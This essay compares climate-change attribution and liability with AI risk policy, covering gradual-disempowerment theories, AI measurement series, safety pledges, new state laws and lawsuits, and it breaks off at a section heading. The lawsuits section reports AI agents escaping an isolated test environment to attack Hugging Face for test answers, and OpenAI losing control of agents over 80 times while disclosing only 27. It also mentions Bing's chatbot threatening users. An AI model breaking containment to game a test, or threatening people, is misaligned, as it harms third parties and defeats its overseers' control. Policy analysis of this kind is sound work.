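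### How the calculation works

1. Define the event, such as an average temperature above 30°C for three days in a named region.
2. Estimate P1, the chance of such an event in any one year of the present climate, from weather records and models.
3. Estimate P0, the chance in a climate without human influence. Nobody can observe that climate, so researchers simulate it or work backwards from how local extremes have changed as the world warmed. (Researchers studying the harms of AI have no equivalent way to estimate what would have happened without it.)
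4. Report the probability ratio, P1/P0, and the attributable fraction, 1 − P0/P1. Most studies also estimate how much hotter or wetter climate change made the event.

If a flood that used to come once in 100 years now comes once in 20, its annual probability has risen from 0.01 (P0) to 0.05 (P1), so the ratio is 5 and the attributable fraction is 0.8. Over 1,000 years, the present climate would produce about 50 such floods and the old one about 10. Climate change therefore accounts for 40 of the 50, but the calculation doesn't identify which 40.

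Stott and colleagues said that whether warming had simply caused the 2003 heatwave was an "ill-posed question", because almost any such event might have happened by chance. A town suing over one flood therefore has the same difficulty as a single smoker suing a tobacco company.

A fraction of 0.8 also does not mean that climate change caused 80% of the damage. If climate change raised floodwater from 1 metre to 1.1 metres, the extra 10 centimetres could add very little damage, or could cause nearly all of it by taking the water over a flood wall. Researchers therefore have to estimate harm separately. In 2016 Daniel Mitchell and colleagues attributed 506 of the 735 heat deaths in Paris in the summer of 2003, and 64 of the 315 in London, to human influence, according to McSweeney (2016).

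### Results within days

World Weather Attribution, a scientific group that began work in 2014, often publishes results while a disaster is still in the news. It can do this because it uses a standard, peer-reviewed method, although the rapid studies usually come out before they are reviewed.

In June 2021 a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest pushed Canada's temperature record from 45.0°C to 49.6°C. Just over a week after the peak, World Weather Attribution reported that without climate change the heatwave would have been at least 150 times rarer and about 2°C cooler. The group doesn't always find a human influence, and later that year it concluded that natural variation explained most of the drought behind a food crisis in Madagascar.

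Speed matters because a quick study can connect the disaster to the underlying trend while people are still paying attention.

### From the atmosphere to a company

Anyone who sues over climate damage needs a defendant, and source attribution can help identify one by estimating how much of a change in the climate is due to a particular emitter. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, Callahan and Mankin (2025) did this for 111 large fossil-fuel producers, counting the emissions from burning the fuel they sold.

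1. They ran a simple climate model with all the world's emissions and again without one company's. The difference is that company's contribution to warming. Chevron's was about 0.025°C by 2020.
2. They used the results of 80 more detailed climate simulations to estimate how that warming changed the five hottest days of the year in each region.
3. They applied a statistical relationship between heat and economic growth. Tropical regions lose more than one percentage point of growth for each extra degree on those five days, while temperate regions lose much less.

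| Producer | Losses from extreme heat, 1991–2020, in trillions of dollars (90% range) |
|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 2.05 (0.85–3.64) |
| Gazprom | 2.00 (0.83–3.55) |
| Chevron | 1.98 (0.79–3.57) |
| ExxonMobil | 1.91 (0.77–3.43) |
| BP | 1.45 (0.59–2.60) |
| All 111 | 28 (12–49) |

Removing one company at a time mirrors the "but for" test in law, which asks whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's actions. The results are much less certain for a single event. Chevron's estimated share of the losses from Russia's 2010 heatwave is $2.8 billion, with a range from a $7.7 billion loss to a $1 billion gain.

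The totals also depend on when the counting starts. A company with 5% of world emissions is responsible for $4.2 trillion of losses if its emissions count from 1850, $3.3 trillion if they count from 1977, and $2.5 trillion if they count from 1990. Exxon's scientists were already forecasting warming in 1977. Scientific evidence can't determine which date is fair, how much blame belongs to the customers who burned the fuel, or whether to subtract the benefits they got from it. Callahan and Mankin leave those benefits out.

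*Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) examined 213 heatwaves from 2000 to 2023 and the emissions of 180 fossil fuel and cement producers. It found that climate change had made all 213 heatwaves hotter and more likely. Climate change made the median heatwave about 20 times more likely in 2000–2009 and about 200 times more likely in 2010–2019. The producers' emissions accounted for roughly half of the added heat.

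Even the smallest producer, the Russian coal company Elgaugol, made 16 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely. The ratio is this large because the heatwaves had almost no chance of happening before industrialisation, and the company's share of today's risk can still be small. If a heatwave's yearly chance rose from 1 in 10 million before industrialisation to 1 in 50 now, a company responsible for 5% of the increase added a chance of 1 in 1,000. That is 10,000 times the original chance but only a twentieth of today's. Estimates for single companies are also very uncertain because the most extreme heatwaves are so rare, according to Scientific American.

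### In court

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, sued the German electricity company RWE in 2015. A lake swollen by melting glaciers threatened to flood his town, Huaraz. RWE had produced about 0.47% of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions, so he asked it to pay the same share of the cost of protecting the town, about €17,000.

In May 2025 a court in Hamm dismissed the claim because it put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at only about 1%. The court therefore did not need to decide whether RWE's emissions had contributed to the danger. But it held that German law can in principle make a large emitter liable for climate harm abroad, and rejected RWE's argument that the distance ruled this out.

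Two months later the International Court of Justice gave a unanimous advisory opinion on what countries owe each other over climate change. Law students in the Pacific had started the campaign for it, and Vanuatu took their request to the UN General Assembly. The court found that a country may be breaking international law if it fails to take proper care to protect the climate, for example by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels. It may then have to pay compensation if the injured country can show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the damage.

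The judges said that science can help determine whether climate change contributed to an event, but that a court has to decide in each case whether a particular country is responsible for the damage. They accepted that the link between a country's actions and the damage is weaker than for local pollution, though not impossible to prove. The opinion isn't binding, and it concerns countries rather than companies, although it says countries must regulate companies.

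American cities and counties have sued companies. Multnomah County in Oregon blames oil companies for the 2021 heatwave, which killed 69 people there. In its complaint, which Callahan and Mankin quote, the county says the heat dome was "not a natural weather event". That is a stronger claim than a probability ratio can support. According to Gizmodo, no court had penalised an emitter for causing climate change as of September 2025, despite dozens of lawsuits since 2004.

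The main obstacle in the United States is uncertainty over whether state law can be used at all. On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court heard Suncor and ExxonMobil's attempt to stop a suit by the city and county of Boulder, Colorado. More than two dozen similar claims could depend on the ruling (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). The Trump administration urged the justices to end the case (Thakore and Kim, 2026, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*).

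### Superfund laws

Two states tried to avoid proving the link between a company and a particular disaster. In May 2024 Vermont passed a law requiring large fossil-fuel companies to pay a share of the state's costs of adapting to climate change. Its model was the federal Superfund law of 1980, which makes polluters pay to clean up toxic waste. New York followed that December with a plan to collect $75 billion over 25 years from companies each responsible for more than a billion tons of emissions between 2000 and 2024. A company with 5% of the covered emissions would owe $3.75 billion, whether or not it had done anything wrong.

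On 31 August 2026 a federal judge, Brenda Sannes, struck down New York's law. She found "very little daylight" between it and a New York City lawsuit that an appeal court had rejected in 2021 (Leopold, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *Federal Court Blocks New York's $75 Billion Climate Superfund Act*). Both sought payment for emissions around the world, which she held was a matter for federal law. She also held that charging foreign producers would interfere with foreign policy.

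New York could point out that in February the EPA had given up its legal basis for limiting greenhouse gases. Sannes ruled that this made no difference, because Congress had given the EPA the power whether or not the agency used it. A second judge ruled against the law on 23 September (Jones, 2026, *Climate Superfund Ruling Limits New York Law*). New York is appealing both decisions, according to *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings with $75 billion funding plan* (2026).

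The federal government has sued Vermont too. A judge heard arguments in March 2026, Insurance Journal reports, and the case was still pending in early September. Callahan and Mankin write that science is no longer an obstacle to climate liability claims. They may be right, but New York's law would have failed even with better science.

### Objections

Critics of event attribution point out that researchers can change the answer by changing how they define the event. Suppose warming adds 1°C everywhere. If a region's average summer temperature has a standard deviation of 1°C from year to year, a summer 3°C above the old average goes from about a 1-in-740-year event to a 1-in-44-year event, making it 17 times as likely. If the temperature of the year's hottest day has a standard deviation of 2°C, a hottest day 6°C above the old average was just as rare before the warming, but it becomes only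 about five times as likely. Both ratios are correct, but newspapers will probably report the larger one.

One group of scientists concluded that Russia's 2010 heatwave was mainly natural, and another that the record July heat probably would not have occurred without warming. In 2012 Friederike Otto and colleagues showed that the two findings were compatible, because natural variation explained most of the heatwave's intensity while warming had roughly tripled its probability.

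Researchers can limit this problem by fixing the definition in advance. Quilcaille and colleagues took the dates and places of their heatwaves from an international disaster database, so they couldn't choose the definitions that gave the largest ratios.

Model quality is a more serious problem for floods and storms than for heat. *Anthropogenic Greenhouse Gas Contribution to Flood Risk in England and Wales* (Pall, Aina and colleagues, 2011) found that emissions had raised the risk of the autumn 2000 floods by more than 20% in nine out of ten model results, and by more than 90% in two out of three. Increases of 20% and 90% correspond to attributable fractions of 17% and 47%, neither of which would meet a "more likely than not" test.

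The wide uncertainty ranges for heat matter less than they seem to. For the American part of the 2021 heatwave, Quilcaille and colleagues estimate a ratio above 10,000, with a lower bound of seven. Even a ratio of seven gives an attributable fraction of 86%.

The shortage of data in poor countries is a harder problem. The disaster database lists 226 heatwaves, only nine of them in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean. After floods killed hundreds of people around Lake Kivu in central Africa in 2023, World Weather Attribution had too few weather records to estimate the role of climate change. Callahan and Mankin find that heat does the most economic damage in the tropics, so the people with the largest claims may have the weakest local evidence.

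There is also little proof that attribution changes public opinion. In 2025 Viktoria Cologna and colleagues published a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries. People who linked recent extreme weather to climate change were more likely to support climate policies, while exposure to such weather mattered much less. But people who already support those policies are probably more willing to make that link, so the survey can't show that attribution studies would persuade anyone else.

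Some uses of attribution research don't depend on persuading the public. A town deciding how high to build its flood wall needs to know whether a flood that used to come once in 100 years now comes every 20 years, whatever its residents think about the cause.

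## AI since 2023: the case for gradual harm and the dispute over evidence

Climate scientists can estimate how often a flood would occur without emissions because they know what to measure and have long records of it. Researchers who think AI may do harm gradually have neither advantage yet. They have two main theories of how the harm would build up, and they disagree with other researchers about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates.

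### Small harms and a final shock

Most writing about AI catastrophe describes a sudden event, such as a very capable system escaping human control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive route and describes a second route, called accumulative, which has four stages.

1. AI systems do local damage. Faked videos make people distrust the news, for example, or automation puts clerks out of work.
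2. The damage spreads through the links between the economy, politics and the military.
3. Each problem makes others worse. A government that increases surveillance meets resistance, and responds with more surveillance.
4. Society becomes so fragile that a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people can no longer tell real recordings from fakes. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

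The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares this kind of risk to a financial crisis. Suppose ten banks each hold £10 million in spare cash and lend to each other in an emergency. If one loses £30 million, it can use its own £10 million and borrow the rest. If every bank lets its cash dwindle to £3 million, the same loss uses up all their spare cash, but the bank still survives. It fails if they hold only £2 million each, so the banks can lose 70% of their protection before anyone sees a failure.

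Vredenburgh therefore doubts that an accident would force governments to act in time on this kind of risk. Being cautious about each decision separately wouldn't help much either. If each of 1,000 decisions to deploy AI carries a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, an official could reasonably approve any one of them, but together they carry a chance of more than 9%. She suggests testing how much strain a system can take, as central banks now do.

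Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic did disrupt nearly every country, but most economies then recovered, so it is also evidence of resilience. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that this is a reason to build better monitoring, but does not say where the critical thresholds lie. She also compares accumulating AI harms to greenhouse gases, but scientists can measure carbon dioxide in tonnes and have no comparable unit for a society's resilience.

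### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a decline that could happen without a final shock. It starts from the premise that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people vote, shop and protest, and because institutions can't function without human work. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it can't neglect them all for long.

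If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep people in charge will tend to lose to those that don't. Institutions that depend less on people have less reason to serve them. This could happen without any AI system scheming or seizing power, even if each one did what its owner asked.

Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century. If the economy grew tenfold while their share fell to 6%, their total pay would be unchanged, but they could buy only a small part of what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

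Their closest existing example is a state funded by oil revenue, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. Soldiers are another check because they can refuse to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with automated weapons could remove that protection. The obvious remedy, taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, could weaken people's position further because they would depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

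A reasonable objection to the premise is that retired people do little paid work, yet do well in most rich democracies because they vote. Norway also stayed democratic after it found oil. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that elections bind a government only because officials and police would refuse to help it ignore the result, and that AI could replace those people too. Much therefore depends on whether voters would limit that replacement while they still could.

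In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both theories include only feedback that makes things worse and treat the public as onlookers. People usually fight back against disruptive technology, from the Luddites who broke machines in 1811 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023. Countries also differ, and the European Union may cushion job losses better than the United States. Kulveit and colleagues, however, expect competition to put any country that holds back at a disadvantage.

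Jedlička is right that the theories neglect resistance, but resistance often fails. The Luddites lost, and although several American cities banned leaded petrol in 1924, drivers were soon buying it again.

### How much evidence should regulation need?

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. That month Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argued that any "highly committal policy" should rest on evidence that meets "a high evidentiary standard". The 17 researchers wanted studies of marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also asked for more transparency from developers, an early-warning system, and a blueprint matching possible findings to policy responses.

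Newsom vetoed SB 1047, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, observed that many people calling for evidence-based policy were critics of the bill who doubted that AI could be catastrophic.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is skewed, so waiting for more favours the industry. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Social effects are harder to study in a laboratory than test scores, and AI companies fund or employ many of the researchers. A record without accidents can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

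Their solution depends on distinguishing substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, through requirements such as testing, record-keeping and reporting, and is comparable to requiring nutrition labels on food. Weak evidence can be a good reason to delay substantive regulation, but it is also a reason to introduce process regulation sooner.

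Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures. In February 2025, the EU had nine fully in place and the United States had one. Compulsory records would also counter the advice lawyers commonly give companies to avoid writing down dangers that a court might later read about.

They expect critics to call the rules burdensome, and reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of this. Critics may also object that process rules lead to stricter ones, which they say would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. Both replies are fair, though neither includes an estimate of the cost. Most of the measures also apply to one developer's systems at a time, so officials would learn little from them about harm that builds up across many companies' products.

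### Is this the tobacco argument again?

Casper and colleagues place the calls for more evidence in the tradition of organised efforts to cast doubt on the harms of smoking and climate change. They print three unattributed quotations, which are hard to tell apart, and invite readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from a doctor's testimony to Congress on tobacco in 1965, one from a letter by members of Congress about SB 1047, and one from Fred Singer on climate in 1990. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 researchers, including a vice-president at Meta, had business ties that the 2024 statement did not disclose.

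The quotations prove little, because honest scientists and hired ones both ask for more research. The undisclosed ties are a better reason for suspicion, and several of the researchers listed outside interests when they published a fuller version of the statement in 2025. But the researchers used the statement to ask AI companies to reveal more about their products, whereas tobacco companies spent decades avoiding such disclosure about their own. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against judging the group from quotes out of context, and they thank Bommasani for discussions.

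The evidence on AI was also much thinner than the evidence on smoking in 1965, after the study of British doctors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) summarises what an international panel of 96 experts had concluded about AI by early 2025.

- **Clear evidence of harm:** scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and breaches of privacy.
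- **Growing but incomplete evidence:** large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control.

Asking for more proof that cigarettes were harmful in 1965 meant ignoring extensive evidence, but it was reasonable in 2024 to want more proof about loss of control of AI. The argument for waiting was already weakening by June 2025, because OpenAI had by then reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

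Leaded petrol in 1925 is a closer match for AI than tobacco in 1965, because the product was new and the evidence was still ambiguous. The government's worst mistake was arguably leaving follow-up research to the industry. A rule requiring independent blood tests and published results, which is a form of process regulation, might have settled the argument decades earlier. This history supports what Casper and colleagues recommend, even though their tobacco comparison is unfair to the people they criticise.

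The two sides have since moved closer. The California report, of which Bommasani was a lead writer, cites the tobacco and oil industries as warnings but says AI companies' motives may differ. It recommends public disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protection and reporting of harmful incidents, all of which are on Casper and colleagues' list. It is harder to decide how much evidence would justify stopping a company from releasing a model. The 2024 blueprint was supposed to help with that decision, but Casper and colleagues call the plan for producing it unworkably vague.

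### Candidates for a long measurement series

The long-running measurements of carbon dioxide, ozone and lead were useful because scientists kept using the same method, had a baseline from before the dispute, and were fairly independent of the companies involved. Four kinds of AI data might eventually serve the same purpose.

| Data | What they track | Fixed method? | Baseline | Independent of AI companies? |
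|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | How long a task AI can complete | No, old tasks become too easy | Models from 2019 | Largely |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | How well its models predict text | Yes | Models from 2022 | No |
| Epoch AI's compute estimates | Computing power used in training | Mostly | Models from the 1950s | Yes, but companies withhold figures |
| Incident counts | Harm that somebody reports | No | Weak | Depends on who counts |

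METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. If a model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert five hours, its time horizon is five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the longest time horizon on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

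But the 95% confidence interval for those 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66. The model could do nearly everything in the test, which had few very long tasks. METR had often estimated, not measured, how long those would take a person. An AI test stops tracking progress once models can do nearly all of its tasks, whereas Keeling's instrument measured carbon dioxide as well at 400 parts per million as at 313.

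METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models keep improving quickly at work that a computer can check but are weaker at judgment. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI designed for them were useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these abilities as getting harder to measure. Results from the new tasks can't be compared directly with earlier ones, but METR can partly fix this by running older models on the new tasks, as long as their makers keep them available.

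Pretraining loss is more like a physical measurement. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI published results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, the effective number of options for the next piece of text shrank by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

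The cause of the change is less clear. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so the sudden fall may mostly reflect one company catching up. Broader measures of ability have not broken from their trend in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this gap, which is that models differ in how well they use a longer output.

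Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to compare losses and base shared safety standards on them. Anthropic has published its own curve in response. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Outsiders also can't repeat OpenAI's measurement because the code is private, and publishing it would spoil the test by letting developers train on it.

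Outside evaluators depend on companies in other ways too. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to confidential material, then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR was at least free to disclose the removal.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how many calculations developers use to train their models. Unlike a test score, this number has no maximum, and the California report puts its growth for leading models at about fourfold a year. But companies often keep the real figures secret, so outsiders can't easily check the estimates. Computing power is also only an input, and the same amount produces a more capable model as training methods improve.

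Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has a different weakness. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread its pseudonymous author still adds to, attributes the index's apparent speed-up in 2024 to OpenAI alone. Anthropic's progress sped up separately in late 2025. Each company roughly doubled its pace once, but someone who followed only the best model at any time could think the whole industry had accelerated twice. The World Health Organization's antibiotic resistance figures have a similar problem when new countries join.

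Incident counts come closest to measuring harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents, but there is no agreed rule on what counts as an incident or who must report it. If 100 harmful incidents happen every year and newspapers go from covering 10 to 30 of them, the count triples while the harm stays the same. The count would also miss a gradual loss of influence, which may produce no incidents.

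The other three series track what goes into AI or what it can do, which is like tracking CFC production without measuring ozone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence more directly, through AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much popular culture people still create. They admit that there are few outside reference points for judging how well institutions serve people. Researchers would need to start soon, because it will be hard to reconstruct a baseline once companies have handed most of their decisions to AI.

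One data series, labour's share of national income, already meets all three tests fairly well. Government statisticians were estimating it long before the debate about chatbots began. A sustained fall would be a warning, though trade or weaker unions could also cause one. A steady share would show only that people were still being paid, and they could still have lost much of their say over what companies and governments do.

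## AI since 2023: pledges, laws, lawsuits and international bodies

Governments acted on AI without waiting for a long series of measurements. Since 2023 they have tried most of the tools they used on older harms, starting with voluntary pledges, which take the least effort.

### Pledges and company frameworks

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

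In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies had done what it promised. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

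A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about security, and some of those that scored zero on securing model weights hardly develop models. The larger weakness is that the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, so the public can't tell whether companies kept them. Governments did measure how far the European carmakers fell short of their target.

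At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. The frameworks were due by February 2025, when The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original signatories had not kept every part of the promise. Late that year, eight of the 20 companies still had no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

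*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would have reached 54%, so higher scores were already achievable. The researchers work for SaferAI, which developed the benchmark. They scored what companies had written, which may differ from what those companies do.

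All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. Under its 2025 framework, for instance, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments weakened in later versions without a clear reason.

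Anthropic now publishes safety goals with target dates and archives each goal after it has "completed or meaningfully modified" it, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It met one goal, on finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months early. Dated goals are easier to check than vague thresholds, but Anthropic still sets them and can change them.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed the general release of its newest models by six weeks to improve their safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Few of the older voluntary pledges led a company to delay its main product, even briefly. But nobody outside Anthropic can enforce the delay, and Amodei himself is calling for legislation.

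### What the new laws reveal

American states have since turned parts of these pledges into law. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047.

| Law | In force | What it makes visible |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety frameworks, serious incidents within 15 days, protected reports from whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety frameworks, serious incidents within 72 hours |
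| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Results of yearly independent audits, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | Safety frameworks that developers of the riskiest models give the EU's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | December 2027 and August 2028 | Technical records and logs of how systems behave |

The state laws mostly regulate process. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A vague framework is also harder to break, so the fine may discourage companies from being specific.

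SB 53 is poorly suited to cumulative harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If AI-assisted fraud cost 10 million people $200 each over a year, the $2 billion of damage would fall outside the definition because no single incident caused it.

The EU's high-risk rules would reveal more about slow, cumulative harm. They cover AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, where one system can repeat a small mistake thousands of times. But a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules by 16 months for most of these uses and by a year for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

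Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their own frameworks, and audits could help with this. Checking whether a model is safe is harder. *Position* (2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour can't verify the safety claims that governments now demand.

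Two companies have given outside evaluators access without waiting for a law to require it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which may also publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays.

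These terms are far better than the ones the US Bureau of Mines had when it studied leaded petrol, when Ethyl could veto the results. Anthropic compares METR's staff to examiners who work inside a bank, but METR can only report what it finds, while a bank examiner represents a government that can order the bank to change.

### Lawsuits

California has sued OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures involving a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing experimental models on cybersecurity tasks in what was supposed to be an isolated environment, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. They reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

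On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for misleading the public about its safeguards and for creating a public nuisance, a claim that states had also used against opioid companies. Bonta argues in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. He says OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

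OpenAI replies that every major AI developer has this problem and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

During Bonta's investigation, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta complains that the company otherwise answered his subpoenas with little more than published material and a few dozen redacted messages. Discovery could reveal much more, unless the two sides settle first.

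The penalties may be small. California can ask for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If a court counted 80 violations, the total across both entities would be $400,000. A court could count many more, for example one for each customer OpenAI misled. But California also wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI works, and those would probably matter more.

Earlier AI lawsuits have made internal documents public, mostly on subjects other than harm to users. Authors suing Meta over copyright obtained messages in which employees worried about downloading pirated books to train its models. Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's move away from being a nonprofit revealed years of emails among its founders. None of these documents is as damaging as the 1963 memo in which Brown & Williamson's lawyer called nicotine addictive. At least eight states are suing OpenAI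 over harm they say ChatGPT did to children and adults, and those cases may reveal more about what the company knew.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco judge to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they rely partly on the companies' own public warnings. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

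People suing AI companies can quote interviews instead of spending decades obtaining private admissions, as people suing tobacco companies did. But a warning about what AI might do is not an admission that a product has hurt anyone. The nonprofits also have to show that they lost money or property, so they argue that the danger forced them to divert resources from other work. A judge could reject that argument without considering whether AI is dangerous, much as the German court dismissed the Peruvian farmer's case without ruling on RWE's emissions.

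### International bodies and red lines

The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, 11 months after governments agreed to it in principle. The planned panel on antibiotic resistance still doesn't exist. The AI panel's 40 experts summarize the evidence each year, but they may not recommend policies or cover military AI.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 members, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join the convention promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But each government can choose how to apply those principles to private companies, and national security is exempt. The convention has no binding limits or trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol.

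The United States and China have only begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After another meeting in November, President Trump said both countries wanted "joint guardrails", but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

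Some campaigners want AI to have an equivalent of the 2°C limit. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that no country would allow. Governments have not agreed on any. The thresholds in the Seoul frameworks can't serve as a focal point either, because each company chose its own.

The closest thing to a shared measure is the amount of computation used to train a model. SB 53 treats a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵. But in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet about as much as it did in 1990, but as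 training methods improved, more capable models would fall below a fixed computation threshold unless governments kept lowering it.

### Was the July break-in a focusing event?

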